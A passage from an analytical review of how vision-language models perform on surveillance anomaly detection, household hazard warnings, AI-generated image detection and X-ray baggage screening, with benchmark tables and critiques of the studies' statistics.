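| ShanghaiTech, long ChatGPT prompt, 3 s | no | 2.86% | 100% | 0.06 |
| | yes | 8.89% | 90.32% | 0.16 |
| CHAD, long Gemini prompt, 2 s | no | 2.13% | 92.86% | 0.04 |
| | yes | 33.59% | 90.23% | 0.48 |
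| CHAD, researchers' own prompt, 3 s | no | 7.76% | 98.46% | 0.14 |
| | yes | 6.66% | 90.16% | 0.12 |

The F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.48 are the best on each dataset. Without the list, recall on ShanghaiTech stayed below 10% in 37 of 39 settings, and precision was 100% in 24 of them. That precision means little because so few clips were flagged. The published percentages fit a test set with about 315 anomalous three-second clips, so the 100% in the first row comes from about 14 flagged clips.

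With the list, the same prompt found about 168 of those anomalous clips and raised about 39 false alarms. Incidents would be much rarer on a real camera. If anomalous clips were 100 times rarer relative to normal ones, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of only 4%.

### Lack of guidance or lack of sight

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacks "intent" (direction about what to look for) rather than "sight". The increase from 14 to 168 flagged clips partly supports them. Since one extra sentence was enough for the model to flag those clips, it could very probably already detect the signs in them.

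But the extra sentence changes the question. A model asked about unusual or unsafe behaviour might reasonably classify a cyclist on a footpath as normal, whereas a list that includes cycling defines this as an anomaly. The list may also make the model more likely to answer "1", because it suggests that there is an incident to find. The long ChatGPT prompt indicates that this tendency matters a great deal. It contained the same list for the same clips, yet recall reached only 9%, compared with 53% for the medium prompt.

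A list does not always help. It lowered both recall and precision when used with the researchers' own prompt on three-second clips from CHAD. This was the only one of the 78 comparisons in which F1 fell, and the drop was small, so it may be noise.

Even the best prompts missed 47% of the anomalous clips on ShanghaiTech and 66% on CHAD. Some of these misses could well be perceptual failures. Calculating the false-positive rate from precision and recall requires knowing the share of anomalous clips. If half the ShanghaiTech clips were anomalous, the false-positive rate in the best setting would be about 12% and the sensitivity measure d′ would be about 1.2, half that of a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

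A single digit also cannot show whether the model gave the missed clips a higher probability of an incident than the normal ones. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, tested this on four other models, all open and with seven to eight billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about short segments of UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos of crimes, accidents and normal activity. About 8% of the frames in the test videos are anomalous. They scored each segment twice from the same output, once by the answer itself and once by the probability of "yes".

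The average AUROC was 0.722 for the answers and 0.853 for the probabilities. Even among segments the models had labelled "no", a higher probability of "yes" went with a larger share of anomalies. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the answers did not convey, which is consistent with Yao and colleagues' interpretation. But the probabilities were still far from good enough for an unattended alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they identified 16% of the anomalous frames, compared with 1% for the answers.

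A better decision threshold recovered only part of the lost AUROC, because yes-or-no verdicts still leave items with the same answer unranked. A ranking matters to an operator who reviews the most suspicious clips first, but an operator who needs a single alarm would benefit only from the better threshold.

Nobody has published this ranking test for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on ShanghaiTech or CHAD, so we don't know how well the explanation applies there. Picture quality may matter as well. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (Domingos, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias towards "normal" in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's F1 for detecting anomalies was 40% on UCF-Crime, where many videos are blurry, and 79% on a collection of clearer videos. Asking a series of questions about the scene, followed by questions aimed at crime, raised the UCF-Crime figure to 52%,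 a gain of 12 points compared with the 39-point gap between the two collections.

Yao and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about quality, because the model did worse on CHAD than on ShanghaiTech even though CHAD has a higher resolution. Neither comparison isolates the effect of resolution, because the events also differ. A fair test would show the model the same videos at two resolutions.

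### Alarms before anything has happened

In tests of household robots, many models have the opposite problem. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 videos of robots doing something hazardous at home, such as putting a sealed plastic container in a microwave. Some videos come from a physics simulator and others from the video generator Veo 3.1. Annotators marked when the action first visibly headed towards danger, when harm became highly probable, and when the harm occurred.

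The models were given each video in two-second windows. For each window, they had to describe the action and then either answer "Safe" or give the time the danger began. The table shows the timing of the warnings as percentages of all videos. The best window for a warning runs from the first visible sign of danger to the last moment a system could intervene.

| Model | Before any visible danger | In the best window | Later | Missed |
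|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9 | 13.9 | 19.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7 | 7.3 | 26.5 | 55.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 87.8 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. InternVL3.5-8B had the best overall score in the study, even though more than half its warnings came too early. Every video in the benchmark contains a hazard, so the premature warnings, which Pu and colleagues call false alarms, can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate for safe scenes. Two annotators of the same video disagreed by 1.1 seconds on average about when the danger first became visible, so a warning that was premature for one may have been timely for the other.

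The same model can both raise false alarms and miss incidents. GPT-5.1 often warned too early, but when a robot put a sealed container in a microwave, the model described the placement as gentle and answered "Safe" throughout.

Pu and colleagues also built a system to reduce premature warnings. A small model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, screens the video continuously and passes doubtful moments to a larger one. Premature warnings fell from 45% with the small model alone to 25% with both. However, about half of that drop was offset by an increase in warnings that came after harm had become highly probable. Warnings in the best window rose only from 13% to 15%.

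In a separate test, the models rated the severity of each hazard on a four-step scale. The models, especially the smaller ones, tended to rate severity too high, although some mid-sized models rated it too low. The models' instructions may explain part of the overrating. They put any fire or electrical hazard to property at the top level, whereas the published criteria for the annotators based the rating on the cost of the damage.

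A test needs safe videos to measure real false alarms. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which were leading models in spring 2026 but have since been overtaken. Claude Opus 4.7 raised at least one false alarm on 46.7% of the safe videos.

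Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on home and fixed-camera footage than on dashcam footage. In home and fixed-camera footage, it raised a false alarm on 22.7% of the safe videos, and its first warning was well timed on 56.2% of the dangerous ones. On dashcam footage, the figures were 81.9% and 6.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home usually looks different from normal activity, as with a fall or open flames, while ordinary traffic looks much like the traffic just before a crash. They have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

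Repeated questioning also increases false alarms. The models judged a three-second window every 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second video gave them about 24 chances to raise one. If each window had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 71% of such videos would get at least one. The true figure would be lower because overlapping windows are not independent. Even so, a false-alarm rate that looks acceptable for single clips can be too high for continuous monitoring.

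Across all the models, 43% of well-timed first warnings were unsupported because they named the wrong source of danger. In one case, a model warned of a pedestrian on the crossing when the danger was a car crossing against a red light. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first warning came at the right time in 30.8% of the dangerous videos, but was both well timed and right about the source in only 20.0%.

Models that gave more correct warnings also tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of 0.64). Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models differ mainly in how readily they warn. That is probably too strong, since a correlation of this size accounts for only about 41% of the variation.

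### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

One possible reason for over-flagging is that models treat anything odd as dangerous. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) separates hazards from anomalies in a set of 610 generated still images. A hazard is a source of immediate physical harm, and an anomaly is something unexpected in its setting. An image can show either, both or neither. A person in a red costume at an emergency scene may be odd but harmless, while a weapon may be dangerous without being out of place.

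The researchers gave the models both definitions and told them to decide the two labels independently. They evaluated equal numbers of images from the four groups, so half the images were hazardous and the false-positive rate can be calculated from precision and recall. With instructions alone, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 89% of the hazardous images and about 27% of the harmless ones. The figures were 88% and 19% with four solved examples in the prompt, and 96% and 36% with step-by-step questions.

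Given only the instructions, GPT-4.1, an older model, flagged 95% of the hazardous images and about 43% of the harmless ones. Even the best combination of model and prompt got 23% of the individual hazard and anomaly labels wrong.

Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models confuse oddness with danger. The false-positive rates above are compatible with that, but they average over odd and ordinary images, so they can't show how much of the over-flagging is due to oddness. The researchers also tested their prompt on an earlier set of 200 images labelled only as safe or dangerous, treating a verdict of merely anomalous as safe. Without solved examples, it was significantly more accurate than the earlier study's prompt, which asked for a choice between safe and dangerous. The separate label for oddness may have helped, but some of the gain may come from the new prompt's definition of a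 hazard. The prompt did badly on this set when solved examples were added, although they had helped with hazards in the generated images.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) looks for the source of such errors inside a Qwen model. It tests the model on the danger of being struck on a building site, using images in which the relevant objects are near each other and images in which they are safely apart. The model raised 263 false alarms on the images with a safe distance. In 154 of those cases (59%), its internal signals correctly represented both the objects and the distance between them. The paper proposes that the model has learned to associate the objects with danger whenever they appear together, and that this association outweighs the visual evidence.

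As in the ShanghaiTech result, the model probably has evidence that it doesn't use, but here that evidence points to "safe". The 55 missed hazards in the same experiment had different causes. Only four fell into the category that dominated the false alarms, while 21 involved a misjudged distance.

### What reverses the bias

The prompts probably explain part of why the models missed incidents in the ShanghaiTech experiment and warned too early in Pu and colleagues' study. Several of the ShanghaiTech prompts stated that routine behaviour is normal, while Pu and colleagues told their models that their mission was to protect the family and that they must give a timely warning. However, the two studies also used different videos and models, and nobody has swapped their prompts to see how much the wording contributes.

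In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) gave small open models from 2025 the same prompts and asked them to label whole UCF-Crime videos as normal or abnormal. When the prompt included a short definition of the task, InternVL3-2B found 11% of the abnormal videos and raised no false alarms, while Gemma 3 4B found 98% but also flagged about 69% of the normal videos. Changing the model was therefore enough to shift the main error from missed incidents to false alarms.

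The prompt also had a large effect on recall. InternVL3-2B's recall was 34% with a two-sentence instruction, 42% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and below 1% when it included labelled examples.

*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models. Each model described a video in words, and a separate text classifier chose the label that best fitted the description. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on average but tended to increase false alarms. Without examples, the false-positive rates on a collection of fight videos ranged from 8.5 to 24.5%. An operator therefore cannot assume that a prompt that made one model more cautious about raising alarms will do the same to another, and has to measure missed incidents and false alarms again after every change of model or wording.

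### A model trained on surveillance footage

Borodin and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on 1,610 UCF-Crime videos, about half of them abnormal. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The table compares the models before and after training, all with the short definition of the task. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

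| Model | Recall before | False-positive rate before | Recall after | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 11% | 0% | 86% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 75% | 13% | 85% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 69% | 94% | 18% |

Training corrected both biases. InternVL3-2B began to flag abnormal videos, and Gemma 3 4B stopped flagging most of the normal ones. Gemma 3 4B's d′, a measure of how well it tells the two kinds of video apart, also rose from about 1.5 to 2.5.

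The results come from one dataset, with training and test videos of the same kind, so they do not show how the models would perform on new cameras. More than half the test videos were abnormal. If only 1% were, about 33% of the videos flagged by the trained InternVL3-2B would be abnormal. That estimate is rough because it is based on only two false alarms among what appear to be 112 normal videos, although the official test set has 150.

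## AI-generated images accepted as real

A person can usually recognise the sign of danger in surveillance footage once someone points it out, but a generated photograph may contain no recognisable sign that it is fake. For example, a customer who wants a refund can attach a picture, convincing in every detail, of a cracked phone that never existed.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested models on pictures of this kind in June 2026. They collected 200 authentic photographs, 20 for each of ten categories of evidence common in consumer and insurance disputes: product defects, spoiled food, defective clothing, damaged electronics, household damage, car damage, receipts, deliveries, weather damage and plant damage. GPT-4o wrote a prompt from each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from every prompt, producing 1,200 synthetic images.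 Four VLMs from late 2025 labelled all 1,400 images as real, synthetic or unsure. 136 people without forensic training also judged 20 images each, half of them synthetic. The table shows the percentage of images that each labelled synthetic.

| Source of the images | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
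| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5 | 28.0 | 24.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| Real photographs (false positives) | 35.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People did no better than chance on images from the hardest generators, and rejected more than a third of the real photographs. The models rejected none of the 200 real photographs, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. The photographs came from public collections and web searches, so the models may have been trained on some of them and might reject a customer's new photographs more often.

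Each model's results varied about twice as much between image generators as between types of evidence. People's errors depended on the type of evidence. They rejected 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases and warped paper, and accepted 43% of the synthetic pictures of damaged electronics. Gemini 3 Flash did best on receipts, judging 90% of them correctly.

Synthetic images made up six-sevenths of this test, but they are presumably rare in most streams of real claims. Suppose that 10% of the pictures an insurer receives come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and the rest are genuine. Gemini 3 Pro labels 93% of the generated pictures and all the genuine ones "real". A "real" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.93 and lowers the probability of a fake only from 10% to 9.4%. A "synthetic" verdict from the same model would mean the picture was almost certainly fake. A layperson's verdict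 would change the probability to 8% if it was "real" and 13% if it was "synthetic".

### Caution or blindness

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models can distinguish synthetic images from real ones better than people can, but call an image synthetic only when the evidence is very strong. They combined each verdict with the model's stated confidence into a single score. A synthetic image scored higher than a real one 81% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for Qwen3-VL-235B, compared with 69% for people.

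These AUROCs are less encouraging than they look, because a yes-or-no verdict alone already has an AUROC equal to its balanced accuracy (counting ties as half). That was 79% for Gemini 3 Flash and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, so their stated confidence added only one or two points. Stated confidence added nine points for GPT-5.1, so a lower decision threshold could recover some of its misses, but it made the ranking worse for Qwen3-VL-235B. Token probabilities might reveal more than stated confidence, as they did for surveillance video, but the Gemini models' misses look mostly like a failure to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones.

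A vote among the models would not help much, because all four missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed about 10%. People's errors overlapped much less with the models', so a person and a model together could catch more.

Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs with tools built to detect fake images in *VendorBench-100*. In July 2026 they ran 36 systems on 79 fake and 21 real images, chosen to be difficult. The fakes include face swaps, stills from generated videos and small AI edits of real photographs. Of the 100 images, 78 are no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The table shows all five commercial services, all seven VLMs and two of the 24 open detectors.

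| System | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | commercial | 98.7% | 14.3% | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | commercial | 83.5% | 9.5% | 0.890 |
| TruthScan | commercial | 35.4% | 0% | 0.923 |
| Hive | commercial | 30.4% | 0% | 0.900 |
| Sightengine | commercial | 25.3% | 0% | 0.702 |
| GLM-5.2 | VLM | 89.9% | 100% | 0.470 |
| Gemini | VLM | 51.9% | 4.8% | 0.700 |
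| Claude Opus 4.8 | VLM | 35.4% | 0% | 0.791 |
| Qwen | VLM | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.678 |
| Nemotron | VLM | 23.3% | 4.8% | 0.632 |
| GPT | VLM | 22.8% | 9.5% | 0.621 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | VLM | 16.5% | 0% | 0.533 |
| DRCT | open | 35.4% | 9.5% | 0.866 |
| dima806 | open | 100% | 90.5% | 0.655 |

Six of the seven VLMs leaned towards "real", as in the legal evidence study. GLM-5.2 did the reverse and flagged every real photograph as fake, yet its accuracy was 71%, the highest of the seven, because most of the images were fake. TruthScan and Hive ranked the images very well but still missed about two thirds of the fakes, so a better threshold would help them more than it would help the VLMs, whose rankings were weaker.

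I would not read much into small differences here.

Each real photograph accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the false-positive rate, and even a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once and identified three of the VLMs only as Gemini, GPT and Qwen.

### Portraits that look more real than photographs

*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, October 2026), a study of faces, shows how quickly generators change the result. It tested six VLMs on 50 real portraits and 350 generated ones. The newest models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, already had successors when it was published. GPT-5.2 did best, averaging 78.8% accuracy on single images, where guessing gives 50%.

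Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell from 79.4% on portraits by Gemini 2.5 to 50.4% on portraits by Gemini 3, and from 66.1% on GPT-Image-1 to 54.5% on GPT-Image-1.5. One exception to this trend was Seedream, where accuracy rose from 59.5% on version 4.0 to 64.9% on version 4.5.

The models also received pairs of portraits, one real and one generated, in random order, and had to pick the generated one. When Gemini 3 had generated the portraits, Gemini 2.5 picked correctly in only 21.3% of pairs. A general tendency to answer "real" can't explain this, because the model had to choose one of the two. A model that detected no difference would be right about half the time, so Gemini 2.5 evidently detected some difference but misjudged which image was generated.

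### Coherent pictures and invented flaws

The reasons models give for accepting a fake are often true of the picture but do little to show that it is real. In the legal evidence study, 96% of GPT-5.1's explanations for a "real" verdict used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible errors. The share was 79% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 45% for each Gemini model and 14% for people. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes, which a participant said nobody would serve together. All four models called the picture real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural textures and lighting. Good generators also produce natural lighting, so it is about as likely to appear in a fake as in a real picture.

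Models make the same mistake with documents. *SYNCRED-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 false notices, receipts, news pages and screenshots made with GPT Image 2, and 450 real images of the same kinds. In one example, a model accepted a false notice of a postponed exam, citing its consistent typography, layout and paper texture. Models cited layout or templates in 66% of their explanations for missed fakes, and the conventions of apps and screenshots in 61%. These explanations may not reflect what caused the verdicts.

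The 15 VLMs in that study, none newer than spring 2026, detected 31% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 17% of the real images. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than most, detecting 69.5% of the fakes and flagging 4.0% of the real images. GPT-5.4 detected 11.5% of the fakes and flagged 2.4% of the real images. Hive's commercial detector detected 75% of these fakes and flagged 0.9% of the real images, but it detected 30% of the fakes in VendorBench-100, so a detector's score on one collection is a poor predictor of its score on another.

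Models can also make the opposite error and report a flaw that isn't there. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 VLMs on 475 generated images with one obvious flaw each, such as a malformed hand, and 356 ordinary photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a flaw in 99.4% of the flawed images but also in 49.7% of the photographs. The test asked four questions about each flawed image: whether it had a flaw, which part of the picture was affected, which box contained the flaw and what was wrong. Gemini answered all four correctly for only 53.3% of the flawed images. In a picture of a man holding a banana, different models placed the flaw in his left hand, his right hand and the banana's stem, and none described the actual defect.

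On Yang and colleagues' documents, the same Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only 0.4% of the real images and missed 87% of the fakes. Both the images and the question were different here, and the model seldom labelled an image AI-generated, although it reported visible defects far too often when asked about those. *Can GPT tell us why these images are synthesized?* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar effect in older GPT models, which became more likely to answer "fake" as the prompt grew longer.

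Salamon and colleagues, by contrast, found no invented flaws. Each of their six models judged ten portraits five times, and a researcher compared the stated reasons with the images. But the audit counted a reason as invented only if the verdict was correct, so rejecting a real photograph because of an imaginary flaw would have counted as an ordinary misclassification. The audit also relied on one auditor and ten images, so its result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues'.

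### Why general models overlook the traces

Image encoders commonly learn by matching pictures with captions. A real photograph of a cracked phone and a generated one fit the same caption, so this training does little to teach the encoder to tell them apart. Traces of generation can also be very faint, such as slight regularities in how neighbouring pixels or colour channels relate.

A specialised detector can make such traces easier to find by removing the content. MAFDNet, a small network that Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built, does this with fixed filters. One of them subtracts from each pixel the average of the 3 × 3 block around it:

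r = x − Avg₃ₓ₃(x)

One filter subtracts a block's average brightness from each pixel, so a pixel with a brightness of 121 in a block that averages 120 leaves a residual of 1, regardless of what the image shows. Another filter halves the image's size, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original, leaving the fine detail that resizing destroys. The network then learns which patterns in these residuals are typical of generated images. Heavy compression or shrinking can erase the same detail before the image reaches any detector.

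However, a general encoder can keep some traces of image generation in features meant for content. UnivFD, an older detector, trains a simple classifier on the features of CLIP, an encoder that learned from images and captions. After training on Ding and colleagues' images, it reached 78.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. If the encoders inside current VLMs also keep such traces, part of the problem is that these models haven't learned what the traces mean. That would also fit Gemini 2.5's inverted judgments of portraits.

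### Training on labelled fakes

The obvious remedy is to train on labelled examples, and in autumn 2026 Ding and colleagues tested how well this works. Their collection contains 126,600 real images and the same number of generated ones, from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. They first tested 15 published detectors as released, none of them VLMs. Most had an accuracy near 50%, and three each detected at most 0.2% of the generated images. The detectors' scores also did poorly at ranking generated images above real ones, so the decision threshold was not the main problem.

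Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest, which comes from the same 26 generators. They also tested them on DailyBench, a separate collection. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Detector | As published | Retrained, same generators | Retrained, on DailyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.1% / 0.7% | 88.2% / 13.9% | 83.9% / 79.3% |
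| LTD | 3.7% / 3.7% | 97.8% / 23.6% | 94.0% / 90.1% |
| UnivFD | 50.9% / 45.2% | 79.2% / 22.1% | 91.6% / 85.8% |
| MAFDNet | not applicable | 87.3% / 10.3% | 65.3% / 25.7% |

Retraining worked very well on generators the detectors had seen. On DailyBench, however, AIDE and LTD went from missing nearly every fake before retraining to flagging most of the real photographs afterwards. New generators can't explain these false alarms, because the photographs are real. The detectors had probably learned what the real images in their training set looked like and flagged other real images as fake. An operator who retrains a detector on the latest fakes therefore also needs real images from the stream the detector will screen.

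### Detectors that explain themselves

Developers can train a VLM to both detect fake images and explain its verdicts. They pair each labelled image with a written rationale, such as "fake: the left hand has six fingers", and fine-tune the model to produce both the label and the rationale. The rationales come from human annotators or from a stronger VLM, which may be given the correct label before it writes them. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six specialised VLMs, some of which were trained on explanations. FakeVLM learned from descriptions of visible flaws, Veritas++ had extra training on fine detail, and DeepVRM feeds low-level traces directly into a middle layer of the model.

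The six each averaged between 69 and 81% balanced accuracy on eight older collections, but reached only 55 to 68% on Yu and colleagues' own collection from autumn 2026. That collection contains 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, mostly in connection with news events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. The table compares some of the six with general-purpose VLMs and with conventional detectors that output only a score.

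| Model | Type | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | general VLM | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | general VLM | 57.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general VLM | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| FakeVLM | specialised VLM | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| UniGenDet | specialised VLM | 45.0% | 9.6% |
| Veritas++ | specialised VLM | 35.3% | 3.1% |
| B-Free | conventional detector | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| PE-518 | conventional detector | 22.8% | 1.7% |

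The general-purpose models did better on average than both other groups. This doesn't show that specialised training is useless, because some specialised models, such as FakeShield and FakeVLM, build on LLaVA-1.5, which is much older and smaller than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A fair test would compare each specialised model with the model it started from. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best result, but if 1% of images were fake, only about 28% of the images it flagged would be fake.

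Much of the general models' advantage seems to come from knowledge and context. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the picture because the lighting and terrain looked right, despite a warning in the prompt against treating a lack of obvious flaws as proof. Some images included the surrounding social media post. When Yu and colleagues cropped out the post, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall on these images fell from 62% to 34%. Across the eight general models, recall fell most, by 45 points on average, where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text of the claim. Recall barely changed where the crop removed neither.

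Knowledge of events doesn't help a system judge whether an anonymous picture of a cracked phone is real, or detect a small edit to an ordinary scene. In one real case, someone submitted a photograph as proof of having cleared a fire hazard, but two vehicles parked in front of a shop had been edited out. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original photograph and rejected the edited one.

### Do rationales teach evidence or style?

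The training loss gives some reason for doubt. Let V be the image, Q the question, y the correct verdict and r₁, r₂, … the tokens of the rationale. If the verdict comes first, the loss for one example is

L = −log p(y | V, Q) − Σₜ log p(rₜ | V, Q, y, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

If the verdict is one token and the rationale is 100 tokens, 100 of the 101 terms in the loss reward the model for matching the rationale's wording. Many of those words are predictable without the image. For example, "unnaturally smooth" is likely to follow "fake: the skin looks". The model can therefore reduce much of its loss by learning how such explanations are usually worded.

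A rationale written by another model is also limited to what that model can perceive. The four VLMs in the legal evidence study missed 86% to 99% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If a developer told one of them that such an image was fake and asked why, it would probably still give a reason, and a model trained on that answer would learn from an invented flaw. Rationales from people who have marked the flaw in the image avoid this problem, but only for fakes with a visible flaw.

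The existing results don't settle the question. LEGION, a specialised system that marks and explains flaws, chose the right box out of four on fewer than half of Zhang and colleagues' flawed images. It was the best of three such systems and beat the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned something about where flaws are. FakeVLM was trained on descriptions of flaws but still classified half of Yu and colleagues' real photographs as fake, so this training doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise when there are no flaws.

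A direct experiment would train three copies of one model on the same images: one with labels only, one with the matching rationales, and one with rationales swapped at random among the fakes. If the third copy detected fakes as well as the second, the content of the rationales would not have helped detection. A second experiment would test whether the explanation changes when the flaw is removed from an image. Zhang and colleagues' collection already allows this, because 119 of the flawed images have an original without the flaw. For those originals, the correct answer to the questions about the flaw's location and nature was "none". Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that found the most flaws, did not answer all three questions correctly for any of the originals.

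## Prohibited items in X-ray baggage scans

A knife in an X-ray scan of a suitcase is usually visible to a trained screener, unlike the traces in a generated photograph. But a model trained mostly on photographs may not recognise the knife, because scans look so different from photographs. Baggage screening therefore helps to isolate one cause of failure, the unfamiliar type of image.

### Colour, overlap and angle

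An airport scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through a bag at two energy levels. Software uses the two measurements to estimate what the contents are made of and colours them accordingly: blue for metal, orange for organic material and green for inorganic material such as circuit boards. These colours are unrelated to an object's visible colour, so a red apple and a white bar of soap would both appear orange.

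Objects also overlap differently. In a photograph, the nearer object hides the one behind it, whereas in a scan both contribute to the same pixel. By the Beer–Lambert law, the brightness of a pixel is

P = I₀ × e^(−φ)

I₀ is the strength of the beam and φ is the optical depth, which increases with the material's thickness and how strongly it absorbs X-rays. Where two objects overlap, their optical depths add up, so the shares of the beam they let through multiply. If a book lets through 50% and a shoe 40%, only 20% gets through both. The overlap appears as a dark patch whose outline matches neither object. Items can also lie at angles that are rare in photographs, and people may hide them or take them apart.

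*STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of general-purpose models failing on baggage scans. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both replaced long ago, described two scans without finding the prohibited item in either. LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, described the images as medical scans.

### How STING-BEE learned to read scans

Velayudhan and colleagues trained STING-BEE, a VLM, on STCray, their own dataset of 46,642 baggage scans from a single model of scanner. They packed prohibited items into bags, varying each item's position and angle and the clutter around it. Building the dataset, including scanning and labelling, took about 3,109 hours. It has 21 categories, which are "non-threat" and 20 types of item: explosives, guns, 3D-printed guns, bullets, knives, blades, cutters, razors, scissors, other sharp items, syringes, hammers, pliers, wrenches, screwdrivers,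 handcuffs, lighters, batteries, power banks and nail cutters.

Software wrote a caption for each scan by filling a template from the packing records, so the captions are correct about the contents even where a person looking at the scan might overlook an item. However, the captions also name items that hardly show in the scan, so a model trained on them may learn to name items it can't detect in the image.

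Velayudhan and colleagues turned the 30,044 training scans into four kinds of exercise: naming the categories present, locating a named item, describing the scan with positions included, and answering questions in a conversation. GPT-4 wrote the conversations from the captions alone, with instructions to write as if it were looking at the scan and to avoid uncertain answers. The instructions allowed questions about absent items, which the model being trained should learn to reject, but they did not provide for examples where the answer is that the scan is unclear.

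STING-BEE uses the components of LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model. The first training stage used the naming, positioning and conversation tasks. The second added descriptions with positions, along with about 25,000 synthetic scans made by inserting projections of threat items into scans of ordinary bags. Both stages trained the projector and, through LoRA, the language model.

The table compares the results with those of general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024. The classification and location tests use other collections, mostly SIXray and PIDray, whose scans come from other machines. The questions come from STCray and those two collections. A location counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least a quarter of the total area they cover.

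| Model | Classification F1 | Questions answered correctly | Items located correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| STING-BEE | 34.7% | 52.8% | 21.5% |
| STING-BEE, trained on labels and boxes only | 22.1% | 41.8% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5, fine-tuned | 28.3% | 45.1% | not given |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 7.4% | 41.9% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 31.3% | not given |
| Qwen2-VL | 18.6% | 27.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 13.4% | 23.5% | 5.3% |

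The two LLaVA 1.5 rows give the fairest measure of the effect of training on scans, because they show the same model before and after that training. Its classification F1 rose from 7.4% to 28.3%, while its score on the questions rose by only three points.

The question scores need some caution. GPT-4o got 16.2% on the reasoning questions, although the published sample question has three options, so guessing would give 33%. Refusals or answers in the wrong format may explain part of the low score. In five of the seven question categories, the scores of STING-BEE and the original LLaVA 1.5 also differ by an exact whole number of points (27.76% and 13.76%, for instance), although the paper gives them to two decimal places. Independent measurements would rarely produce this, and Velayudhan and colleagues don't explain it.

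### Newer general models overtake it

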